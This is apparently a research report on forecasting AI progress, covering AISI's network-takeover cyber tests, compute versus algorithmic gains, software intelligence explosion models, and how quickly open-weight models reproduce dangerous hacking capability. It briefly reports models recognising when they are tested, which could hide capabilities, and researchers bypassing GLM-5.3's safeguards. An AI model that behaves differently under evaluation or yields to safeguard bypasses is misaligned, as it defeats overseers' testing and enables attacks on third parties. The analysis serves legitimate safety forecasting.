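In December 2026, AISI reported an unusually sharp increase in a dangerous capability. It had tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network, while its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. They completed 11 and 12 runs respectively, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

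The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Every run used the same network, so 12 successes show that the model is reliable on that network but don't show that it would succeed against 12 different companies.

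Other tests of the same two generations showed a smaller change. The table includes results from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
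| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

The formula for tasks with many steps explains part of the contrast. If a model succeeds in all 11 of its runs, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 5%, errors per step would have to fall about 11-fold between the two models even to reach 76%. On Irregular's tests, excluding the elite challenges, the same calculation gives falls of only 1.6- to 4.3-fold. The comparison is rough because Irregular's scores are averages over many challenges, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra did not just make fewer mistakes. Constantin reports that the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. Such skills might explain the change from never finding a way in to always finding one.

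A forecaster trying to predict when this would happen from a public decomposition of AI progress would not have known how long a time horizon Zero Energy required, because AISI designed the test only after Mythos Preview had beaten the easier network in April. Even if the forecaster had known that it required a time horizon ten times longer than the best current model's, the predicted date would have depended heavily on how fast algorithms improve. With the exponent from Whitfill and colleagues, a tenfold longer horizon takes about 160 times more effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year, the wait is 11 months if algorithms improve 50× a year and 26 months if they improve 2×. These two rates are the ends of the 80% range that Ho gives in Epoch AI's newsletter.

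A forecaster could instead extrapolate the cyber time horizon directly. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, which is 27 months at the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, or 16 months at the 4.7-month doubling time it estimated in February 2026. This forecast is not much more precise, but it needs fewer assumptions. The split between compute and algorithms becomes more useful when compute growth is about to change.

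### The record of cyber forecasts

Formally scored forecasts of dangerous capabilities are hard to find. The closest substitutes are trends that researchers published before newer models came out. AISI cautions that its trend for cyber time horizons is not a prediction, and extrapolating it would have substantially underestimated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That trend had a doubling time of 4.7 months, already much faster than AISI's previous estimate. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

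A seven-month error matters to anyone preparing for such models. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Trends in dangerous capabilities are also hard to follow once models reach the limits of a test. AISI's cyber tasks include only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be for the model to start failing. Researchers can build harder tests, as AISI did, but a new test has no past results to extrapolate from.

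Testing one generation of models gives little warning of what the next can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached a new threshold. GPT-6 Astra then solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

In that case, a warning came from tests of the new model itself. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary results could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Such a warning gives defenders only the time between the first tests and the release to prepare. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often recognise when they are being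 tested, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities and provide no warning.

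## What timeline and takeoff forecasts take from the decomposition

Timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and takeoff forecasts estimate how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research. Both usually need a figure for algorithmic progress. If developers keep adding compute at the usual pace, an error in that figure may move the predicted date by a year or two. The same error can move it by decades if compute stops growing, as forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume.

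### Where forecasts use the split

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 was for years the best-known timeline forecast. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time. The forecast date depended on how fast spending rose, hardware got cheaper and better algorithms reduced the compute needed. Epoch AI's Anson Ho recounts that the median date was originally around 2050, and that the writer Scott Alexander thinks this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Cotra had deliberately lowered the estimate of software progress, partly because progress on benchmarks can exaggerate progress on real tasks.

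*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, also treats effective compute as the main driver of what AI can do. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of the tasks that people do for a living. The model splits the cost of effective compute into two factors:

cost of one effective FLOP per year = 1 / (H · S)

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S is the number of effective operations that each real one is worth. Both improve with spending on research. For software, the rule is

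growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is research spending, φ sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, λ sets how much extra spending helps, and θ is a constant. Better hardware improves only the chips that companies buy from then on, but better software improves every chip they already own. Crediting a past gain to software instead of hardware therefore makes the simulated economy respond faster to research. *GATE* acknowledges that its single number for software cannot represent gains that vary with the scale of computation.

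Takeoff forecasts depend on the split more directly. Three examples from 2025 are the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project; Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*; and Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, all three adapt a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which research effort is a single quantity that raises the level of technology. Forecasters use the historical rate of algorithmic progress to estimate how much improvement a given amount of effort has produced.

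### An example with frozen compute

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times more effective compute than today's best models have. If compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor g, the wait in years is

ln 1,000 / (ln c + ln g)

When compute is frozen, c is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so algorithms have to supply the whole factor of 1,000.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Wait if compute grows 5× a year | Wait if compute is frozen |
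|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 3.7 years | 26 years |
| 3× | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1.8 years | 3 years |

The slowest rate gives a wait about twice as long as the fastest if compute keeps growing, and almost nine times as long if compute is frozen.

The forecaster in this example is unsure how fast effective compute grows in total, but even someone who knows the total exactly can divide it incorrectly between compute and algorithms. Suppose effective compute has grown 15× a year, which a forecaster divides into 5× from compute and 3× from algorithms. Suppose also that half of the apparent algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, actually came from old inventions becoming more valuable as training runs grew. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, the wait is still 2.6 years, as predicted. If compute freezes, only the other half of the algorithmic progress continues, at about 1.7×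 a year, and the wait is 12.6 years instead of the predicted 6.3.

### Returns to research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the standard takeoff model in its simplest form. Let A be software quality and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The parameter λ measures how much extra labour helps, given that researchers may duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

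dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, or r, is greater than 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down because each improvement contributes less to the next one than the growing difficulty takes away.

To estimate r from history, forecasters divide the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. The software efficiency figure comes from the split between compute and algorithms. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4× a year since late 2022. If research effort has grown at the same rate, algorithmic progress of 1.3× a year implies an r of 0.3, 3× implies 1.3 and 10× implies 2.7. Whether the model predicts an explosion therefore depends on which rate of algorithmic progress forecasters use.

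Published estimates of r are mostly a little above 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI software in 2025 and found central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, though two of their three 90% intervals extend below 1.

Chan and colleagues use the averages from that study, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to show how fast a takeoff could be. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows research.

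They also warn that scale-dependent gains bias estimates of r upwards, because compute was growing rapidly in the period the estimates come from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) illustrates this effect with a hypothetical figure. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r should be half as large, which could well prevent an explosion. Halving the central values from Ho and Whitfill's study gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold.

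In the example from Chan and colleagues, if the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5 and λ were 0.70 instead of 1.40, each doubling would take 24% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than 18 years.

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools models use. A more capable model may also be worth more than a larger number of weaker ones, since even a large team of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

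### Capability as a product

Estimates of r usually rely on an assumption that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls misspecified. The assumption is that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A × T

Under this formula, doubling A always has the same effect as doubling T. An analyst who knows C and T can calculate A as C/T and treat growth in A as algorithmic progress. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, which suggests that an algorithm's benefit depends on T.

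As an extreme alternative, the paper offers

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms now help only up to the level that compute can exploit. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, in arbitrary units.

| | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 |
| After doubling A | 2,000 | 100 |
| After doubling T | 2,000 | 400 |

If the second formula is right, doubling compute quadruples capability in this example. An analyst who calculated C/T would find that it rose from 10 to 20 and report that algorithms had become twice as efficient, although nobody had changed them. If compute then stayed at 20, no algorithm could raise capability above 400. Automated researchers might discover better algorithms, but these would not raise capability until someone built more data centres.

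The relationship is probably somewhere between the two formulas. Some past inventions gave about the same gain at every tested scale, which the second formula doesn't allow when compute is scarce. The largest gains do seem to grow with compute, but nobody has tested this near 10²⁶ FLOP.

The historical pattern may not be a fixed property of algorithms either, because developers who expected compute to keep growing may have favoured methods suited to large runs. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers would have a strong incentive to get more out of the existing amount. Economists call this directed technical change. It makes an explosion at fixed compute more plausible than the second formula suggests, but nobody has measured how many such improvements remain to be found.

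Despite its criticism, the paper uses the product formula for a rough test of whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. It puts the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research effort at 3× a year, which makes the returns to research 1. It calculates that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI made engineers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the gain was about 9% per point. The paper calls even this an overestimate, but predicts that the gain per point will rise as models improve.

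Scale dependence would raise the threshold. If algorithmic progress were half as fast at fixed compute, and nothing else in the calculation changed, each point would have to add 31% to research productivity. Under the second formula, with compute already scarce, no increase in research productivity would be enough.

### Progress at fixed compute

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Tillman uses the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much slower past progress would have been without more compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× at the growing budgets developers used, a halving time of about seven months. With budgets held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155×, a halving time of about 13 months.

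Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from one invention, the transformer. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale multiply to only about 2.6×, or one halving about every eight years from 2012 to 2023.

The seven-month figure is probably out of date. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at the compute frontier grew about 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023, a halving time of 11 months. Dividing this growth rate by recent staff growth gives an r of about 0.9, compared with 1.3 for the usual estimate of 3× a year. The comparison is rough because research effort probably grew more slowly in the earlier years, and the study leaves out post-training and most improvements in data.

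The 13-month figure depends heavily on the choice of 10¹⁸ FLOP, as Tillman acknowledges. If developers had had 2025 budgets all along, replacing 2017 methods with 2025 ones would have given the full 21,400×, most of it in a single jump when they adopted the transformer. Low compute slows progress in this counterfactual, but an explosion in the near future would start from very high compute. A takeoff forecast therefore depends on how many inventions that work well at today's scale remain undiscovered.

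Tillman sees arguments for both a higher and a lower chance of an explosion. The argument for a lower chance is that forecasters who believed the halving time was eight months should now expect one closer to 13 months if compute is fixed. If the future resembles the past, progress without more compute will be slower than they thought.

The argument for a higher chance is that each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth using, and the next set could be much richer than the ones researchers have already explored. If developers first scaled training runs to 10³² FLOP, automated researchers might find many algorithms that would have been useless at 10²⁷. Tillman compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that no other primate's can.

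The second argument is weaker as a prediction because it gives no reason to expect the next set of algorithms to be richer rather than poorer. It mostly widens the uncertainty, though it also suggests that the compute available when an explosion begins could matter a great deal, even if it then stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the related point that, if gains depend on scale, a year of algorithmic progress may raise capability much more for a developer with a large fixed budget than for one with a small budget.

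Many estimates of r assume that algorithms improve 3× a year, but Ho's best guess for all software progress is now about 10×, which alone would roughly double r. A second correction would lower r. Ho knows of no takeoff model that treats the growth of training compute as a source of software progress, so all of them may overstate how much research effort contributes. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before examining the evidence, though still possible. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15%.

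Ho is doubtful partly because researchers should already have found inventions that give huge gains at fixed compute if they were easy to find. The strongest reply is that much recent progress may come from better data, which might not need larger training runs. Automated researchers could perhaps keep building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning indefinitely.

Forethought is only partly convinced by this reply. Companies have improved their data largely by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying bankers to demonstrate financial modelling. Once models surpass the best experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, which is harder. A forecast that extrapolates past gains from data would then predict progress that is too fast. But the same difficulty would apply to every later generation of models, so Forethought expects that each step would take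 longer but progress would still accelerate. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

Experiments may be a tighter constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that an explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Scale dependence makes such growth more likely, because a small experiment can miss a method that works only in large runs, or favour one that stops working in them. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. However, researchers already use small runs to predict the results of larger ones, and automated researchers might get better at it.

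The dispute also affects proposals to control AI development. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict algorithms research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability will fall 3× a year. At that rate, after five years a run at the limit would match one of about 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP today. If the compute needed halves every 13 months instead, the run would match one of only about 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Tillman concludes that a cap on compute would work better than its supporters feared, and that banning research would be less necessary. That conclusion relies on a rate measured at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed limit.

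The AI Futures Project's later plan, *AI 2040*, would instead let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Tillman thinks it would be difficult to slow algorithmic progress while compute grows, because more compute makes good algorithms easier to notice. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× at today's budgets, and someone would soon find it.

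### Two conditions for an explosion

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, objects to a different part of the standard model, the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. His *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides AI research into tasks, all of which have to be done. AI progress can then help by increasing the share of tasks AI can do, which he calls capability, or the work AI does with each unit of compute, which he calls efficiency.

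An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but human researchers still have to do the rest, which limits overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

Each condition is a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, it is the usual r:

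efficiency returns = efficiency growth / research effort growth = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.92 means 2.5× a year. The ratio for capability is

capability returns = (k · s · h) / ((1 − σ) · research effort growth)

Here h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, 1.93 a year, and s is the share of that growth due to software, which Tadepalli sets at 0.46 using the split by Whitfill and colleagues. The parameter k, 1.31, reflects how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The parameter σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli takes its value, 0.61, from *GATE*. The result is 3.45, well above the threshold.

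Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability grows fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency grows fast enough | 7% |
| Neither grows fast enough | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower ratio in 80% of draws.

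Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The share of time-horizon growth due to software, the other input that comes from separating compute from algorithms, accounts for only 1% of the uncertainty.

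The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ greatly.

| Evidence | Growth per year (logarithmic) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Statistical fit to language models (Ho and colleagues) | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Image classifiers (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Scale-independent changes only (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.09 | 1/6 |

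The last row represents the possibility that most past progress depended on growing compute. It lowers the average, but its rate of 0.09 would almost certainly never come up in the simulation's 200,000 draws, because Tadepalli samples the rate from a single distribution centred on 0.92, with a 95% range from 0.42 to 2.02. If the rate were 0.09, the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1, and the model would rule out an explosion.

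If each of the four estimates had its own distribution and were drawn in proportion to its weight, the headline result would hardly change. By a rough calculation, the efficiency condition would hold in about 57% of draws, compared with 56% in the paper. The one in six draws that used the low estimate would almost all fail, but the others would succeed more often because that estimate would no longer pull down the average. But much of the uncertainty would then be about whether past gains depended on scale.

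The 0.09 is probably too low for a world with fixed compute. It comes from the 2.6× that remains after removing every scale-dependent change, including the transformer, but a scale-dependent invention still gives a gain at a fixed budget. Tillman's 155× over eight years, which includes the transformer's gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, equals 0.63 a year. That rate would make the efficiency ratio about 0.7, much closer to the threshold but still below it.

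Tadepalli prefers the estimate with half the weight because the number of automated researchers depends on how much compute a model needs to run, not to train. However, that estimate relies on a few models with downloadable weights over a short period. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more compute on training it, or by distilling a larger model. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. If so, part of this progress also depended on growing training compute, and it would slow down in an explosion.

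Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the limits on compute for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. It also never reaches full automation of research and leaves out the possibility of AI choosing research directions better than any human, which is central to *AI 2027*.

### How forecasts have done

Past forecasts are little help in judging which split is right, because they were predictions of results that depend on all the inputs together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions in a survey with the outcomes. Forecasters expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40%, and it reached 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, but the best score was 72.6%. Their largest error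 was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the best score was 82%, 20 points higher than they predicted.

These forecasts were mostly close, but they don't show which inputs forecasters judged correctly. The low prediction for Cybench could come from underestimating compute, algorithms, training data or the benefit of letting models think for longer. An accurate prediction, like the one for FrontierMath, could result from two errors that cancel out.

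Suppose one forecaster believes that compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, while another believes the reverse. Both expect effective compute to grow 15× a year, so a survey that scores only total progress cannot show which of them is right. Their forecasts would differ if the growth of one input changed. For example, if compute stopped growing, the first would expect a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute to take 6.3 years, and the second would expect it to take 4.3.

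Forecasts of effective compute itself have the same limitation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 METR survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. The outcome will show whether progress sped up, but faster chip production could cause a speedup as easily as automated research could.

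Forecasters could test the split by predicting the best score any developer will achieve each year with a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Predictions for several amounts would also test whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls for measurements of this kind because a software intelligence explosion would require large improvements at a fixed amount of compute.

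## How soon a dangerous capability becomes cheap to reproduce

The first developer to build a model with a dangerous capability pays for all the research and training that led to it. Later developers know that the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and may be able to train on the first model's answers. The cost of matching an existing capability can therefore fall much faster than the cost of reaching a new one.

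The relevant cost depends on whether the follower needs to train a model or only run one. A government that wants its own model has to pay for training, but a criminal only needs to run a model and may avoid the training cost by using an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download.

### The catch-up estimate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Unlike the usual figure of 3× a year, this includes gains from post-training. The institute advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

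MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, in steps of five points, it selected the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The table shows some of these lines.

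| Score reached | Models on the line | Period covered | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

Each line has at most eight models, and the same model can appear on several lines. Every line for a score of 25 or more covers less than a year, so a few months of noise can produce a very large annual rate.

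MIRI calculated the 60× figure as a weighted mean of the slopes on a log scale, choosing the weights by judgement. It gave no weight to the lines for scores of 50 and above, which have only one or two models each. The line for a score of 45 accounts for 30% of the weighted total, and leaving it out would lower the mean to about 25× a year. The median slope, 16× a year, is the safer summary because it doesn't depend on how steep the steepest lines are.

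The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its score, not because training became ten times more efficient in a week. Without Grok 3, that line's slope is still over 3,000× a year. Removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that used a lot of compute, lowers the overall mean only to 44× and leaves the median at 16×. Inefficient early models therefore explain only a little of the high estimate.

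Drawing also on earlier research, MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200. It predicted that by September 2026 some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, with about a twentieth of the training compute.

A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with 11 times less training compute, a rate of about 46× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. By MIRI's preferred estimates, running those tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. MIRI thinks this matters little for catastrophic misuse, because the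 cost of running a model for one attack is usually small compared with an attacker's budget.

### The falling price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of use directly. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the cheapest price per token on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted

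ln(price) = b₀ + b₁ · ln(score / (1 − score)) + b₂ · t

where t is time, so b₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score.

Between April 2024 and late 2025, prices fell 5× to 10× a year among the models that offered the best combination of price and score at release. Among all models, the fall was almost a factor of two smaller.

Prices fall because algorithms improve, chips get cheaper, and companies cut their profit margins when rivals appear. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for open-weight models alone and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining price decline of 3× a year to algorithms. This assumes that margins on open-weight models stayed about the same. If companies hosting them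 also cut their margins, the estimate would overstate algorithmic progress.

The rate at which prices fall varies greatly with the difficulty of the target. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, is closer to hacking, but the study had only 21 prices from 19 models on it, too few to establish that there was any progress.

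AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These differences are equivalent to yearly price falls of 15× and about 9,000×. Both comparisons are between a closed model and an open one, so differences in profit margin could account for much of the gap, and neither gives a usable trend.

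### Why distillation confuses the attribution

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. If one developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher, and another then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student that performs equally well, comparing the two training runs suggests a 100× gain in efficiency. But the student depends on the teacher's outputs, so producing it takes 1.01×10²⁶ FLOP in total.

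The second developer gets the full 100× reduction in compute because it didn't have to train the teacher. The world as a whole gets part of that reduction if the teacher has many students. With 100 students, training the teacher and all the students takes 2×10²⁶ FLOP in total, or 2×10²⁴ per student. But the reduction is available only after someone has trained the teacher, so it cannot bring forward the date when a capability first appears. Including the 100× in a model of frontier progress would therefore be a mistake.

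MIRI includes distilled models in its estimate because followers will normally use whatever models already exist, which is reasonable for a forecast of how capabilities spread. The Rosetta Stone study excluded them from its main estimate, which was meant to measure what a single training run achieves. Including them changed the results little. This is at most weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because developers often don't disclose whether they used it, and some of the models the study kept may also have been distilled.

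Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason for the price study's figure of 3× a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. The faster price falls at high scores fit this explanation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible cause, along with wider use of mixture-of-experts designs, which would produce the same pattern. Training the same small model with and without a teacher's outputs, and comparing the compute needed for a given score, would help distinguish the two explanations.

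Experiments at small, fixed budgets find much slower progress than MIRI. Tillman estimates a halving every 13 months, or 1.9× a year, for a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the experiment that crossed recipes with datasets found about 1.6×. Distillation could explain part of the difference. The small experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and they measure text prediction or easy quizzes. None of their models could attempt the harder tasks in MIRI's index. The slow rates are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a follower can copy a current model. If researchers had no stronger model to copy, MIRI's faster rates would not be a reliable guide to what they could achieve either.

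### How far behind open-weight models are

A more direct approach is to measure how long it takes before anyone can download an equivalent model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

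These lags grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. The figures leave out unreleased models, so a company may have first reached that score earlier. Raschka used a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, because the tests in the main index change between versions. Those changes also make it hard to check MIRI's prediction for September 2026 without running new models on the old tests.

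Epoch AI found a similar overall lag with its own index, averaging four months from January to May 2026. Public benchmarks may make followers look better than they are, since developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions.

Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking ability than they do overall. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was four months behind on short tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it concluded that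 the gap was narrowing. It warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump made by Claude Mythos Preview in April.

One case suggests that a dangerous capability can be reproduced within months. Mythos Preview was the first model to build complete, working attacks on software without human help, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can do the same. Using simple techniques, the researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They published through Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but independent work supports the main point. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet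 sent to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks that could steal a visitor's files and passwords. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

That is a measured price for a dangerous capability, but it covers only the cost of running the model. The fixes also showed where the flaws were, which made the task easier than finding unknown ones. A single price is also not enough to calculate how fast the cost is falling.

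The evidence for biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks. Success on such tasks doesn't establish that the model could guide someone through laboratory work.

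Reproducing a capability can be expensive even when the lag is short. Z.ai or Amazon may have spent nearly as much on training as the company it was catching up with. But people who download the resulting model pay nothing for its training, and fairly soon they need only ordinary hardware to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

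### Caps on training compute

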